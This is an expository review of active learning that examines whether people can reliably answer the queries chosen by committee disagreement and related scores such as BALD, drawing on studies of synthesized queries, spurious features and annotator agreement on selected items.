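# Can people answer the questions that model disagreement selects?

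## What makes a machine-chosen question answerable?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples that people label for it. In ordinary supervised learning, people label a large collection first and the program learns from it. An active learner starts with a few labels, selects an input whose label looks likely to help, passes it to a person, retrains on the answer and selects again. Each input passed to a person is called a query. Active learning aims to save labeling work, which can be considerable. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the separate sounds of recorded speech can take 400 times as long as the recording. Much of the theory counts queries and assumes that the answers are correct, but researchers had to consider early on whether people could give correct answers.

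Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, trained small neural networks on queries that a program built from scratch. The program starts from two inputs with different labels. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so the program requests the label of the midpoint, keeps the half where the label must change, and repeats this to close in on the crossing point. For inputs with n coordinates, n such crossing points determine one of the flat boundaries that make up the network. On an artificial task with 200 coordinates and 30 boundaries, this method took an hour and a half to reach 99% accuracy, while 150 hours of standard training left a network that fitted only 90% of its training data. Another program supplied the labels in those experiments, and it could label any point.

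In 1992 the same two researchers reported a failed attempt with handwritten characters and human labelers. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, recount that many of the images the program built contained no recognizable character, only artificial combinations of character images with no natural meaning. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, instead describe a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7", to which people gave very inconsistent answers. These problems differ slightly, because an image with no character in it has no right label, whereas a blur between two digits might have one that people can't consistently identify. Freund and colleagues drew the lesson that queries should be picked from inputs that really occur, though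 they wrote only that this "may" avoid the problem.

### How one set of labels fits several rules

A program needs queries because the labels it already has usually fit more than one rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground both label all such photographs correctly, so testing on more of them can't tell the two rules apart. Each rule that fits the labels so far is a hypothesis, and the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses differ. Here that region contains cows on sand and camels on grass.

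Machine-learning researchers call such data underspecified, an idea for which Lee and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) offers a rough measure of underspecification. Teney and colleagues train many models that perform alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. The number of models they can train this way indicates how far the data are from fixing a single solution. They conclude that a reliable method needs information about the task beyond the labels it already has.

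The same ambiguity arises when the "rule" is a piece of software. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user named Alice who wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own, and who demonstrates the edit on one picture. Her edit fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't Alice, but also programs that blur everyone who isn't smiling, everyone who isn't blonde, or everyone but the leftmost person. In the paper's image-editing tasks, two worked examples left about 1,100 candidate programs on average.

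### Query by committee

A number-guessing game illustrates the standard way to choose among the hypotheses that still fit the labels. Inputs above a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 are positive, and those below it are negative. If the labels so far show that 0.3 is negative and 0.7 is positive, the threshold could be anywhere between them. A label for 0.9 would add no information, because all the remaining thresholds already make it positive. A label for 0.5 would rule out half of them, whether it is positive or negative.

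Information theory puts a number on this. If a fraction p of the surviving hypotheses (weighted by how probable each is) predict one label and the rest predict the other, a correct answer is worth on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is zero when all of them agree and reaches its maximum, one bit, at an even split. Ten questions that each halve the interval shrink it to about a thousandth of its original length. Ten questions at random points shrink it to about a sixth, on average.

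Nobody can measure the whole set of surviving hypotheses for a neural network, or find the input that halves it exactly. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed sampling the set instead. The method trains a committee of an even number of models on the same labels, each drawn at random from the surviving hypotheses. It then looks for an input that half the committee labels positive and half negative, gets its label, retrains the models, and repeats. As the committee grows, the procedure approaches exact halving. Choosing queries this way is called disagreement-based selection.

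Freund and colleagues analyzed a version with only two members. The program draws an unlabeled input and two surviving hypotheses at random, then compares the hypotheses' predictions. If they match, it discards the input. If they differ, it requests the label. For some families of rules, Freund and colleagues proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, under the stated assumption that the labels follow a fixed rule without noise. The labels in their algorithm come from a procedure that always returns the correct one, so no person has to answer the questions.

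### Building inputs or picking them

In theory, a learner can need far fewer labels if it constructs its own queries. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares a learner that can request a label for any possible input with one that must choose from a pool, a fixed collection of existing unlabeled inputs. For example, the pool might be points on a circle, and the rules to be learned might be straight lines that separate positive points from negative ones. A line can separate any single point on the circle from all the others, so if only one is positive, a learner that can test only those points may have to try nearly all of them. A learner that can also test points off the circle can find the line approximately by repeated halving. For straight lines in the plane, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε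 with a pool and like log(1/ε) with constructed queries. At an error of one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors, that means a thousand labels with a pool and about ten with constructed queries.

Selecting queries from real inputs also involves waiting, which a program that constructs its queries avoids. Seung and colleagues point out that as the committee improves, real inputs that split it become rare, and the wait for the next query grows in inverse proportion to the remaining error.

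However, Freund and colleagues give an argument for using real inputs that doesn't depend on labelers being confused. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input, each with its own hidden threshold. A program that builds its own queries could keep halving the possible range of one threshold and never ask about the other. Each query would yield a full bit of information, but the program would keep making mistakes on the other kind, which makes up half of its inputs. Drawing candidates from the real stream prevents this because both kinds keep arriving.

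Constructed queries work fine when no person has to read them. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed its own yeast experiments, each combining a mutant strain with a mixture of nutrients. A laboratory robot carried them out, and the label was whether the yeast grew. This approach cut costs a hundredfold compared with randomly generated experiments. Every experiment has an answer because the yeast either grows or doesn't, however odd the mixture.

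People can't always answer questions about real inputs. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, Schumann and Rehbein (2019) had one annotator (Schumann) label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with the option to skip any that were neutral or made no sense. The annotator skipped 37% of sentences drawn at random from a pool of real reviews and 39% of those the classifier was least sure about. Of the sentences that a text generator composed to lie near the classifier's boundary, the annotator skipped only 21% or 28%, depending on the method. One annotator is limited evidence, and the comparison favored the generated sentences because they were shorter, with a median of four or five words (such as "a complete mess") against nine or ten for the real ones. Still, the results are enough to show that a real input can be unanswerable,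 since a sentence from a film review may express no opinion.

### A case where one label was enough

Lee and colleagues turn the cow-and-camel idea into a working system called DivDis. It is a single neural network with a shared body and several output layers, or heads, each representing one hypothesis. Training uses the labeled photographs plus a second, unlabeled set in which animal and background no longer go together. One part of the training objective rewards every head for classifying the labeled photographs correctly. Another pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabeled photographs toward statistical independence. An optional third part keeps a head from giving the whole unlabeled set the same label.

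Although the aim is disagreement, the objective favors heads whose predictions are independent. A head that contradicted the background head on every unlabeled photograph would still be classifying by background, with the labels swapped. If the unlabeled set contains cows and camels on grass and sand in equal numbers, an animal head and a background head will agree on half the photographs, and knowing one head's prediction will reveal nothing about the other's.

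Training several networks from different random starting points tends not to produce useful disagreement, because they all learn the same easy feature. Lee and colleagues tested this with pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the labeled data, the background always matched the bird, so the background was the easy feature to learn. They measured performance on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Training two networks independently and using a few labels to select the better one gave 36%, while DivDis with two heads reached 82%.

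To choose its queries, the system scores each unlabeled input by the total gap between the heads' predictions. If the animal head gives a photograph of a cow on sand a 95% chance of being a cow and the background head gives it 5%, the gap is 90 points. For a photograph of a cow on grass, the heads might give 95% and 97%, a gap of 2 points. The system obtains labels for the inputs with the largest gaps and keeps the head that got the most of them right.

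On one task, a single label was enough to identify the right head. Each input joined two small pictures, a handwritten digit and a vehicle. In the labeled data, a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, but in the unlabeled data the pairs were mixed. One head learned the digits and the other learned the vehicles, so they disagreed on a pair such as a zero with a truck. With only two possible labels, exactly one head had to be right, and the label showed which. When inputs were chosen at random, it took about 32 labels. This is consistent with a bound Lee and colleagues prove for the case where one head is always right and the other is right half the time, in which about 35 random labels guarantee a 95% probability of choosing the better head. For the larger image and text benchmarks, they used labels for 16 selected inputs.

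The single label was a "ground-truth" label already in the dataset, and Lee and colleagues describe no human labelers answering queries. I think the source of the label matters more here than it would for the cow. Someone who had seen only the training pairs could not tell whether a zero joined to a truck belongs to the first class or the second, any more than the network could, because the answer depends on the experimenters' decision that the vehicle is what counts. People can answer for a cow on sand because they already know what a cow is and can guess that the labels were about animals. The result is good evidence of how few answers the method needs, but it doesn't test whether people could give them.

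### Four conditions

For a query to work when a person has to answer it, four things must hold:

1. The input has a right answer.
2. The person asked can find it.
3. The person reports it reliably.
4. The answer separates the hypotheses.

A query is answerable if it has a right answer that the person can find and report reliably. The answer is useful only if the query also separates the hypotheses. An image of a cow on grass is answerable but useless, because both hypotheses already classify it as a cow. A system ranks possible queries by an acquisition score, which in the methods above measures only separation. Neither H(p) nor the gap between two heads contains a term for the person. An input can therefore score high and still fail any of the other conditions, and there are reasons to expect that this will happen often.

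Baum and Lang's meaningless hybrids cannot be answered because the image contains no character for even a careful, skilled labeler to find. The form of the question determines how the labeler can respond. Schumann and Rehbein's annotator could abstain by skipping the question, but a labeler who must press one of ten digit keys will press one, and the program will receive a label that looks like any other.

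The blur between a 5 and a 7 is a borderline case. Angluin and colleagues note that it is normal for people to be inconsistent about the exact edge of a concept. They suggest that if a person can't say which digit the blur is, it shouldn't matter how the finished classifier labels it. That seems right for the blur itself, but it is less reassuring when a method like Baum and Lang's uses answers about blurs to position a boundary that then determines the labels of clear digits.

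Other queries have a definite answer, but the person being asked has no way to find it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. To separate those two hypotheses, a system would query X-rays of patients who have the condition but no drain yet. Almost anyone could learn to spot a drain, but answering these queries requires recognizing the collapsed lung itself, which takes medical training. A radiologist could therefore answer a query that a hired online worker could not.

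People also make mistakes on questions they are able to answer. Barnaby and colleagues had 18 computer science students answer queries from existing tools that pick the input that best separates the candidate programs. A query about a photograph could require students to mark every face in a crowd correctly. The students' answers were right 64.1% of the time across four kinds of task, and 57.9% of the time for image editing. The same students were right 88.5% of the time when a different tool turned the ambiguity into a multiple-choice question about what the program should do. Most of them evidently knew what the program was for but missed a face or misidentified something in the picture.

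Repeating a question averages out random errors, which vary from one asking to the next, but not systematic errors, which people share and repeat. Suppose a reader has learned to treat a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, much as the classifier did, and sees an X-ray of a patient whose lung has recovered but whose drain is still in place. The reader confidently gives the wrong label, even though the image looks like an excellent query: it has a right answer, the reader has the training to see it, and the two heads disagree about it. A second reader with the same habit confirms the label, and the system keeps the head that relies on drains.

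## Why does choosing by disagreement turn up strange inputs?

The inputs that separate hypotheses aren't a representative sample of all inputs, so we can't assume people will answer them as well as others. They are unrepresentative partly because of how hypotheses survive.

Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, gives the standard formal definition of the disagreement region. If V is the set of surviving hypotheses, the region is

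DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in V}.

If V contains the true rule, a label for an input outside this region adds no information, like the label for 0.9 in the number-guessing game.

Lee and colleagues point out that the hypotheses under comparison all fit the known labels, which limits how much any two of them can differ on similar inputs. Suppose two hypotheses are each wrong on at most 1% of familiar inputs. Wherever they differ, at least one must be wrong, so they differ on at most 2% of those inputs. No such limit applies to unfamiliar inputs. If a pool is 90% familiar and 10% unfamiliar, and the hypotheses differ on half of the unfamiliar inputs, then they disagree on familiar inputs making up at most 1.8% of the pool and on unfamiliar inputs making up 5%, so at least 73% of the disagreements come from the unfamiliar inputs.

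The familiar inputs that still divide the survivors are often borderline. In that game, each label narrows the disagreement region around the threshold. Three halvings shrink the interval between 0.3 and 0.7 to a width of 0.05. After that, a person who can place a number above or below the threshold only when it is at least 0.05 away can't answer any of the queries.

The region of disagreement can also contain many ordinary inputs. One of Hanneke's examples is a rule that marks a single interval of numbers between 0 and 1 as positive. If every label so far is negative, the positive interval could lie in any of the gaps between labeled numbers, so almost every unlabeled number belongs to the region. But at any particular number, only the few hypotheses whose interval covers it predict a positive label, so a committee would be nearly unanimous.

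The mix of inputs a system selects therefore depends on how it uses the region. In 1994 Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a strategy that takes inputs as they arrive and requests a label for any that fall inside the region. Hanneke notes that researchers sometimes call such methods "mellow", because they don't seek out especially informative inputs. Their queries contain the same mix of ordinary and odd inputs as the region itself. A system that ranks the inputs by disagreement and takes the top few gets a different mix.

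### The top of a large pool

A simple committee can show the effect of ranking. Each member predicts wx for an input x, where w varies between members around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The members agree exactly at x = 0, and the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.1 times the size of x.

If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the median spread is about 0.07. In a pool of 10,000, on average one input lies more than 3.9 from zero, so the top pick has a spread of about 0.39. In a pool of a million, that distance rises to 4.9 and the spread to about 0.49. The larger pool contains more extreme inputs, even though the committee and the source of the inputs are the same.

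The normal distribution is a mild case because its tails are so thin. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has a similar hump in the middle but much fatter tails, and the same calculation then gives far larger spreads at the top:

| Distribution of inputs | Median spread | Top of 10,000 | Top of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Student's t, five degrees of freedom | 0.07 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

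For this committee, an extreme input is a good query if the answer is accurate. If every answer has an error of the same typical size, an answer at x = 3.9 determines w almost six times as precisely as one at the median distance of 0.67. That advantage disappears if the person's error is six times as large at 3.9. The advantage also depends on the true rule continuing in a straight line to 3.9, where the learner has almost no other data to check this.

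### Expected information gain

Raw spread is a crude score, because it doesn't distinguish inputs that divide the hypotheses from inputs whose labels are simply unpredictable. A widely used alternative is expected information gain, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). For a committee it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

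BALD(x) = H[average of the members' predictions at x] − average of H[each member's prediction at x].

Suppose two members both assign even odds to a blurred digit that could be a 5 or a 7. The averaged prediction and each member's own prediction all have an entropy of one bit, so the score is zero and the system does not select the image. Now suppose one member assigns a 95% chance to a 5 and the other assigns 5%. The average is still 50%, with an entropy of one bit, but each member's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71 bits. If every member predicts a label with certainty, the second term, the members' average entropy, is zero and the score becomes the H(p) of query by committee.

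The subtraction therefore removes inputs for which every member's predictions are evenly split, but not all meaningless inputs. If one member confidently classifies an image with no character in it as a 5 and the other as a 7, the image scores 0.71, the same as a clear, informative image with those predictions.

Like H(p), the formula has no term for the person who will answer. It simulates the label from the members' own predictions, so it assumes that the person's answer will follow the probabilities predicted by one of the members. If the person guesses at random, the answer carries no information about which member is right, but the score is still 0.71. Adding members or estimating their probabilities more carefully wouldn't fix this, because neither provides information about the person.

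### Information that doesn't help

A correct answer to a high-scoring question may still not improve a model's predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD measures information about a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, whereas people usually want accurate predictions on particular kinds of input. Learning about the parameters improves predictions in a simple linear model, but it may not in a large neural network, where many different parameter settings give the same predictions.

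They prove this with an extreme example. The model is a Gaussian process, which represents an unknown smooth curve by specifying how strongly its heights at any two points are related. The covariance between the heights at points a distance d apart is exp(−d²), which is practically zero once d reaches about 5. The user needs predictions only between 0 and 1, but the learner requests labels at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M².

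When M = 10, the queries are at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. They are so far apart that each label adds new information about the curve, half a bit by the BALD score, for a total of about five bits. But the query nearest the useful range is still 9 units away, and the covariance at that distance is e⁻⁸¹, less than 10⁻³⁵, so the learner knows essentially nothing more about the part of the curve that the user needs. As M grows, the total score goes to infinity while the information about the useful predictions goes to zero.

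Bickford Smith and colleagues accompany the proof with a less contrived experiment. They drew points in a plane from a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and separated two classes with a curved boundary. Each run started with two labeled points from each class and continued until the learner had 50 labels, with 100 runs for each method. With a pool of 100,000 points, choosing by BALD gave much lower accuracy than choosing at random. BALD chose points at the outer edges of the plane, where test points hardly ever fall. Enlarging the pool made its accuracy worse, although the new points came from the same distribution.

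A formula supplied correct labels, so confused labelers can't explain why BALD did badly. It did badly because it used its labeling budget on the wrong inputs. Results might have been even worse if people had labeled the inputs at the edges, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Irrelevant inputs needn't be hard for people, either. In another of their tests, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and the labeling function returned "neither" for the rest. A person can easily label a picture of a 4, but that label does little to help a model tell 1s from 7s. Of their three tests on digits, this one showed the largest advantage for EPIG, their score aimed at predictions.

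A learner sometimes needs information about a model's internals. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that scores aimed at predictions, such as EPIG, don't measure how well a query helps to learn the model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it generalizes from its data. BALD becomes a problem when someone uses it as a proxy for accuracy on ordinary inputs.

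### Questions about pictures

Real pools contain whole groups of odd inputs as well as isolated extremes. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods, including BALD, on models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse.

Researchers trained a model on an entire labeled pool and tracked its confidence in each correct answer during training. In the question datasets they examined, the model never learned 25–30% of the examples, and its confidence on them stayed low throughout. The selection methods chose a large share of these examples early on and moved to easier ones only as fewer remained. When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly these low-confidence examples, the methods became two to three times as label-efficient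 as random choice.

They then read 100 of the hard examples from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some questions have no single right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. Others need outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a blanket. But one group only requires reading, such as finding the first word on a black car. Most people could do that at a glance, but the models couldn't read the text.

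So the inputs at the top of the ranking are strange for the model, and they overlap only partly with the inputs a person would find strange. We can't learn the size of the overlap from this study, because its answers came from existing datasets and no one answered the selected questions afresh. The study does show that unanswerable questions and easy ones can reach the top for the same reason, and that the score doesn't distinguish them.

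### Searching without a pool

Choosing queries from a pool limits how strange they can be, because every input in the pool came from an existing source. A program that searches all possible inputs for the greatest disagreement doesn't have this limit.

Suppose two neighboring pixels in the corner have equal brightness in every training photograph. One hypothesis might add a large multiple of the difference between those pixels to its score for "cow", and another might subtract it. Because the difference is always zero, the two hypotheses make identical predictions on all the photographs, and no amount of similar data will separate them. A search for disagreement can separate them immediately by making one pixel white and the other black. Real photographs have many regularities of this kind, and a search can break all of them together. The result may look like static, or like a normal photograph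 with a faint texture over it.

Small changes can also add up. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the weights of two linear hypotheses differ by only 0.001 on each number, and the search shifts each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction widens the gap between the predictions. The shifts are barely visible, but the gap grows by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the gap by about 0.004. A person might still see a cow in the altered picture and answer correctly, but the answer would then show which hypothesis is more accurate with the added texture, which is probably not the purpose of the question.

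In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues define underspecification using only differences on the sorts of inputs that a model should be expected to receive. Natural photographs fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and if the definition covered the whole space, virtually every model would count as severely underspecified. By the same reasoning, an unrestricted search will nearly always find inputs on which the hypotheses disagree, even if they agree on every natural photograph. Such disagreement is poor evidence that the task itself is unclear.

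### Committees trained to differ

Disagreement also depends on how the committee was built. Methods such as DivDis train committee members to differ, and the objective can reward any difference that fits the labels, whether or not a person would care about it.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compares DivDis with D-BAT, a method that trains a second model to disagree with the first on unlabeled data. Neither method is best in every case, and what the second model learns depends heavily on how often the misleading feature matches the true one in the unlabeled data.

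In the cows and camels example, suppose the first model classifies by background, and the unlabeled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass. A second model that disagrees with the first on all of these photographs labels every animal correctly. Now suppose the unlabeled set contains all four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers. To disagree with the first model on every photograph, the second would have to classify an unlabeled cow on grass as a camel, while still matching the labeled examples, in which a cow on grass is a cow. It could do both only by telling the labeled photographs from the unlabeled ones, perhaps through some accident of the camera or the file format. A query that separated these two models would depend on that accident.

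Large committees make this more likely. A person would think to name two cues in the cow and camel photographs, but a committee of twenty independent members would need another eighteen. Teney and colleagues estimate the maximum number of independent models from the number of dimensions along which the natural inputs vary, which can far exceed the number of features people have words for. In practice they usually found fewer models than this limit, because some of the models they trained did not fit the labels.

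Training the members of a committee to disagree can also make them less accurate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reports that greater disagreement went with lower average accuracy on data like the original training set, unless a further step selected among the models. When such a committee disagrees about an input, the task may be ambiguous for that input, or one of the members may be bad at the task.

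### Pools with ordinary exceptions

In some pools, the inputs that best separate the hypotheses are ordinary. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) again used the pictures of land birds and water birds, but with a background that matched the bird only 95% of the time. One picture in twenty therefore broke the pattern, such as a water bird on land. The system picked these pictures far more often than random choice would have, and a person who knows the birds can label them as easily as any others.

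With the same number of labels, average accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with random choice, and 25 points higher on the mismatched pictures. The system needed only a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of random choice. It also favored pictures that broke the correlation in unedited photographs, where the task was to detect a person and 90% of the training pictures with people also contained a building, but the gain there was only 2 points.

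Tamkin and colleagues ranked inputs by how unsure a single model was, so this isn't strictly a test of committee disagreement, but the two methods should often pick the same inputs here. A model that uses both the bird and the background will be least sure about pictures where they conflict, and a hypothesis based on the bird would also disagree with one based on the background about those pictures.

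Active learning worked only with pretrained models, which had already learned from a large collection of other images. With models trained from scratch, it made no difference or did harm. The researchers found that a simple linear classifier could separate bird types and backgrounds much better using the pretrained models' internal features. A pretrained model is more likely to be unsure about distinctions that a person would also recognize.

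But pretraining isn't enough. One of the models Karamcheti and colleagues tested had been pretrained on pictures and text, and active learning still didn't beat random choice. I suspect much of the difference comes from the pools of examples. Tamkin's bird pictures included a steady supply of clear exceptions, while the models couldn't learn a quarter or more of Karamcheti's picture questions.

With two possible labels, the BALD score can't exceed one bit, so clear exceptions and junk can tie for the highest score. In an invented example, a pool of 10,000 pictures contains 500 mismatched birds and 20 corrupted files, and these 520 pictures all score near the maximum. If the system picks among the 520 at random, about 96% of its queries will be about birds. Without the mismatched birds, all of its queries would be about corrupted files. The same thing could happen gradually in the original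 pool, because once a few answers have eliminated the background hypothesis, the remaining hypotheses agree about the mismatched birds and only the corrupted files still have high scores.

### What it costs to use only real inputs

Restricting a learner to a pool prevents unlimited searches, but it can require many extra labels, as the example of points on a circle showed. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when the learner can avoid needing them.

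The main results concern flat boundaries through the origin in a space of n dimensions. Only an input's direction from the origin affects its label, so what matters is which directions the pool can supply. Sharma's theorem requires that every range of directions, taken together with its opposite, has some chance of occurring, and that no flat surface through the origin holds a positive share of the inputs. If both conditions hold, a learner with an unlimited pool can reach an error of ε with a number of labels that grows like n log³n · log(n/ε). That is close to the n log(1/ε) that even the best methods need in standard cases. If either condition fails, some distributions bring back the gap between 1/ε and log(1/ε) labels from the circle example, however many unlabeled inputs are available.

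The pool learner imitates a learner that constructs its own queries. For each query to be imitated, it waits until the pool supplies an input in nearly the same direction, or in nearly the opposite direction, in which case it reverses the label. The substitute's label can be wrong if the original query lies very close to the boundary, so Sharma adapts an existing algorithm to tolerate arbitrary answers there. Taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because a nearby input on the wrong side of the boundary gets the same wrong label every time.

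Saving labels requires more unlabeled data. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions in n dimensions, halving the permitted angle makes the wait about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as long, which is a factor of 4 in three dimensions, about 500 in ten, and roughly 6 × 10²⁹ in a hundred. This growth comes from the imitation strategy, and Sharma notes that other methods need only about n/ε unlabeled inputs under the same even spread.

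For some distributions, though, every method needs many labels. Sharma constructs one for a learner that can inspect a million inputs in three or more dimensions. In this distribution, 99,999,999 of every 100 million inputs fall into clusters where each label can test only one alternative rule. The rest are spread over all directions, which is enough to satisfy both conditions, but there is a 99% chance that none of them are among the million the learner inspects. The learner then needs at least 100 labels to guarantee an error of at most one in a thousand with reasonable confidence, and this number grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

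The theory assumes that every answer is correct, so it measures what the learner loses by using real inputs but not how much they help the people who label them. It does imply that a pool offers less protection as it grows, because where every direction can occur, a large enough pool contains a near copy of any query the program might have constructed, including the confusing ones. Even a vast collection of photographs, though, won't cover the space of pixel grids or include much static. But Sharma's guarantee can fail for a pool with gaps like that, and the learner may then need many more labels.

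## Do annotators do worse on the items a committee disagrees about?

Few researchers have checked whether people find a committee's queries harder than other inputs. Hachey, Alex and Becker ran one of the most direct tests in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (2005), using abstracts of astronomy papers about quasars. Annotators marked four kinds of phrase: names of instruments, names of celestial objects, types of object (such as "radio-loud quasar") and spectral features (such as an emission line of magnesium). Two PhD students in astrophysics each marked the same 1,000 randomly chosen sentences.

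The committee consisted of two taggers, programs that decide for each token (a word, number or punctuation mark) whether it belongs to one of these phrases. Both learned from the same labeled sentences, but one used mainly features of the words and the other mainly information from outside resources. The measure of their disagreement was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one tagger gives each possible label x the probability p(x) and the other gives it q(x), the divergence is

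D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two taggers predict the same probabilities. If one tagger is 90% sure that a token belongs to an instrument name and the other is 50% sure, the divergence is 0.53 bits. A sentence's score was either the average or the largest value over its tokens. A third score, the F-complement, compared the phrases that the two taggers would mark.

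Hachey and colleagues then sorted the 1,000 sentences by each score and checked how well the students agreed near the top of each list. The students had labeled the sentences in random order, so one set of labels was enough to test all three scores.

### A small drop in agreement

The F-score measures the two students' agreement as twice the number of phrases they marked identically, divided by the total number of phrases the two of them marked. If each student marks ten phrases and eight are the same, the F-score is 80%. It was 85.5% over all 1,000 sentences and lower among the top-ranked sentences under every ranking score. The size of the drop can be estimated from a table of matched and mismatched phrases, where matches total 86.5% for the full set and 83.8% for the 100 sentences with the highest average divergence.

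That means the rate of disagreement rose by about a fifth, from 13.5% to 16.2%. The students rarely confused one type of phrase with another, and more than 95% of their mismatches were over which words to include in a phrase or whether to mark one at all. They agreed least on spectral features, matching on about three-quarters of them, compared with about nine-tenths of the object types. Spectral features made up 35% of the phrases in the top 100, against 28% overall, and this change in the mix accounts for a little under half of the drop in agreement. The rest came from lower agreement on phrases of the same type.

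The correlations are weak as well. Across all tokens, the correlation between the taggers' divergence and the students' agreement was −0.009, practically zero, but most tokens obviously belong to no phrase at all. Among tokens that at least one student had put inside a phrase, it was −0.120. Squaring that figure shows that the taggers' divergence accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in whether the students agreed. For whole sentences, Hachey and colleagues report these correlations:

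| Score used to rank sentences | With students' agreement | With time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence | −0.090 | 0.157 |
| Largest divergence | −0.145 | −0.009 |
| F-complement | −0.143 | 0.082 |

In a sample of 1,000, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.03, so the link with agreement is probably real. But for the average divergence, the correlation shrinks to −0.042 without the sentences in which both students found nothing to mark, and a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. Time per token rose with two of the three scores and stayed flat with the third.

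Sentence length makes these figures harder to interpret. A long sentence has more tokens that might produce a large maximum, and more phrases for the students to differ over. Hachey and colleagues concede that length and the number of phrases are confounding factors. They divided annotation time by length, but this only partly corrects for it, because people may read long sentences more slowly per word.

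### The saving survived

In a separate experiment, the same two students labeled sentences that the committee had actually selected, in batches of 50. A tagger trained on these sentences reached an F-score of 76 after about 24,000 tokens, compared with about 39,000 for random sentences. This 38.5% saving accounts for any extra mistakes the students made, because the tagger was trained on their labels. Selected text would have to take about 1.6 times as long per token to label for the extra time to cancel the saving, but the average times plotted for the re-sorted sentences vary by a factor of less than 1.5.

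The agreement figures may understate how hard the live queries were for the students, though. The re-sorted sentences were the top 100 of 1,000, or the top tenth, while a live batch of 50 came from roughly the top 1% of the unlabeled pool, which held 778 abstracts of about ten sentences each. The live queries would be harder if difficulty keeps rising toward the top of the ranking.

Both students were also specialists. Results from these two annotators don't show whether someone who didn't know what a spectrum was would have done much worse on the top-ranked sentences or equally badly on all of them.

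Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a mistake that both students make counts as a success in the F-score. The students later settled their differences with a senior astronomer and a computational linguist, and their original labels scored 91.9% against the settled version. Deciding each disagreement in favor of one student or the other would have given about 93%, so we can learn little from the 91.9% about mistakes they shared. This test would not show whether a committee selects the sentences on which annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

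### Mistakes by crowd workers

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured actual mistakes more recently in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. They hired workers on Upwork, a freelancing site, to sort news articles, complaints about financial products and summaries of movie plots into four to six categories. Nine or ten people labeled each set of 3,000 randomly chosen texts, at four cents a text, and could enter a zero if they weren't sure. On average, they correctly labeled 74% of the news articles, 79% of the complaints and 57% of the plots.

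Afterwards, the researchers ran several selection methods on these texts. When a method selected a text, the program looked up what one of the workers, chosen at random, had answered. The counts they report give the share of queries that received the correct label:

| Texts | Random selection | Entropy | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71.0% | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| Complaints | 72.0% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
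| Movie plots | 57.0% | 49.9% | 56.9% |

Entropy selection picks the texts a single model is least sure about, and annotators answered its queries correctly 5 to 7 percentage points less often. Each percentage rests on fewer than about 600 queries, so a 5-point gap on one dataset could be luck, but three gaps in the same direction are harder to dismiss. BADGE also favors uncertain texts but spreads its choices over dissimilar ones. It shows no drop, perhaps because the variety brings in enough ordinary texts to offset the hard ones. Totakura and colleagues didn't test a committee, so their results are only indirect evidence about disagreement.

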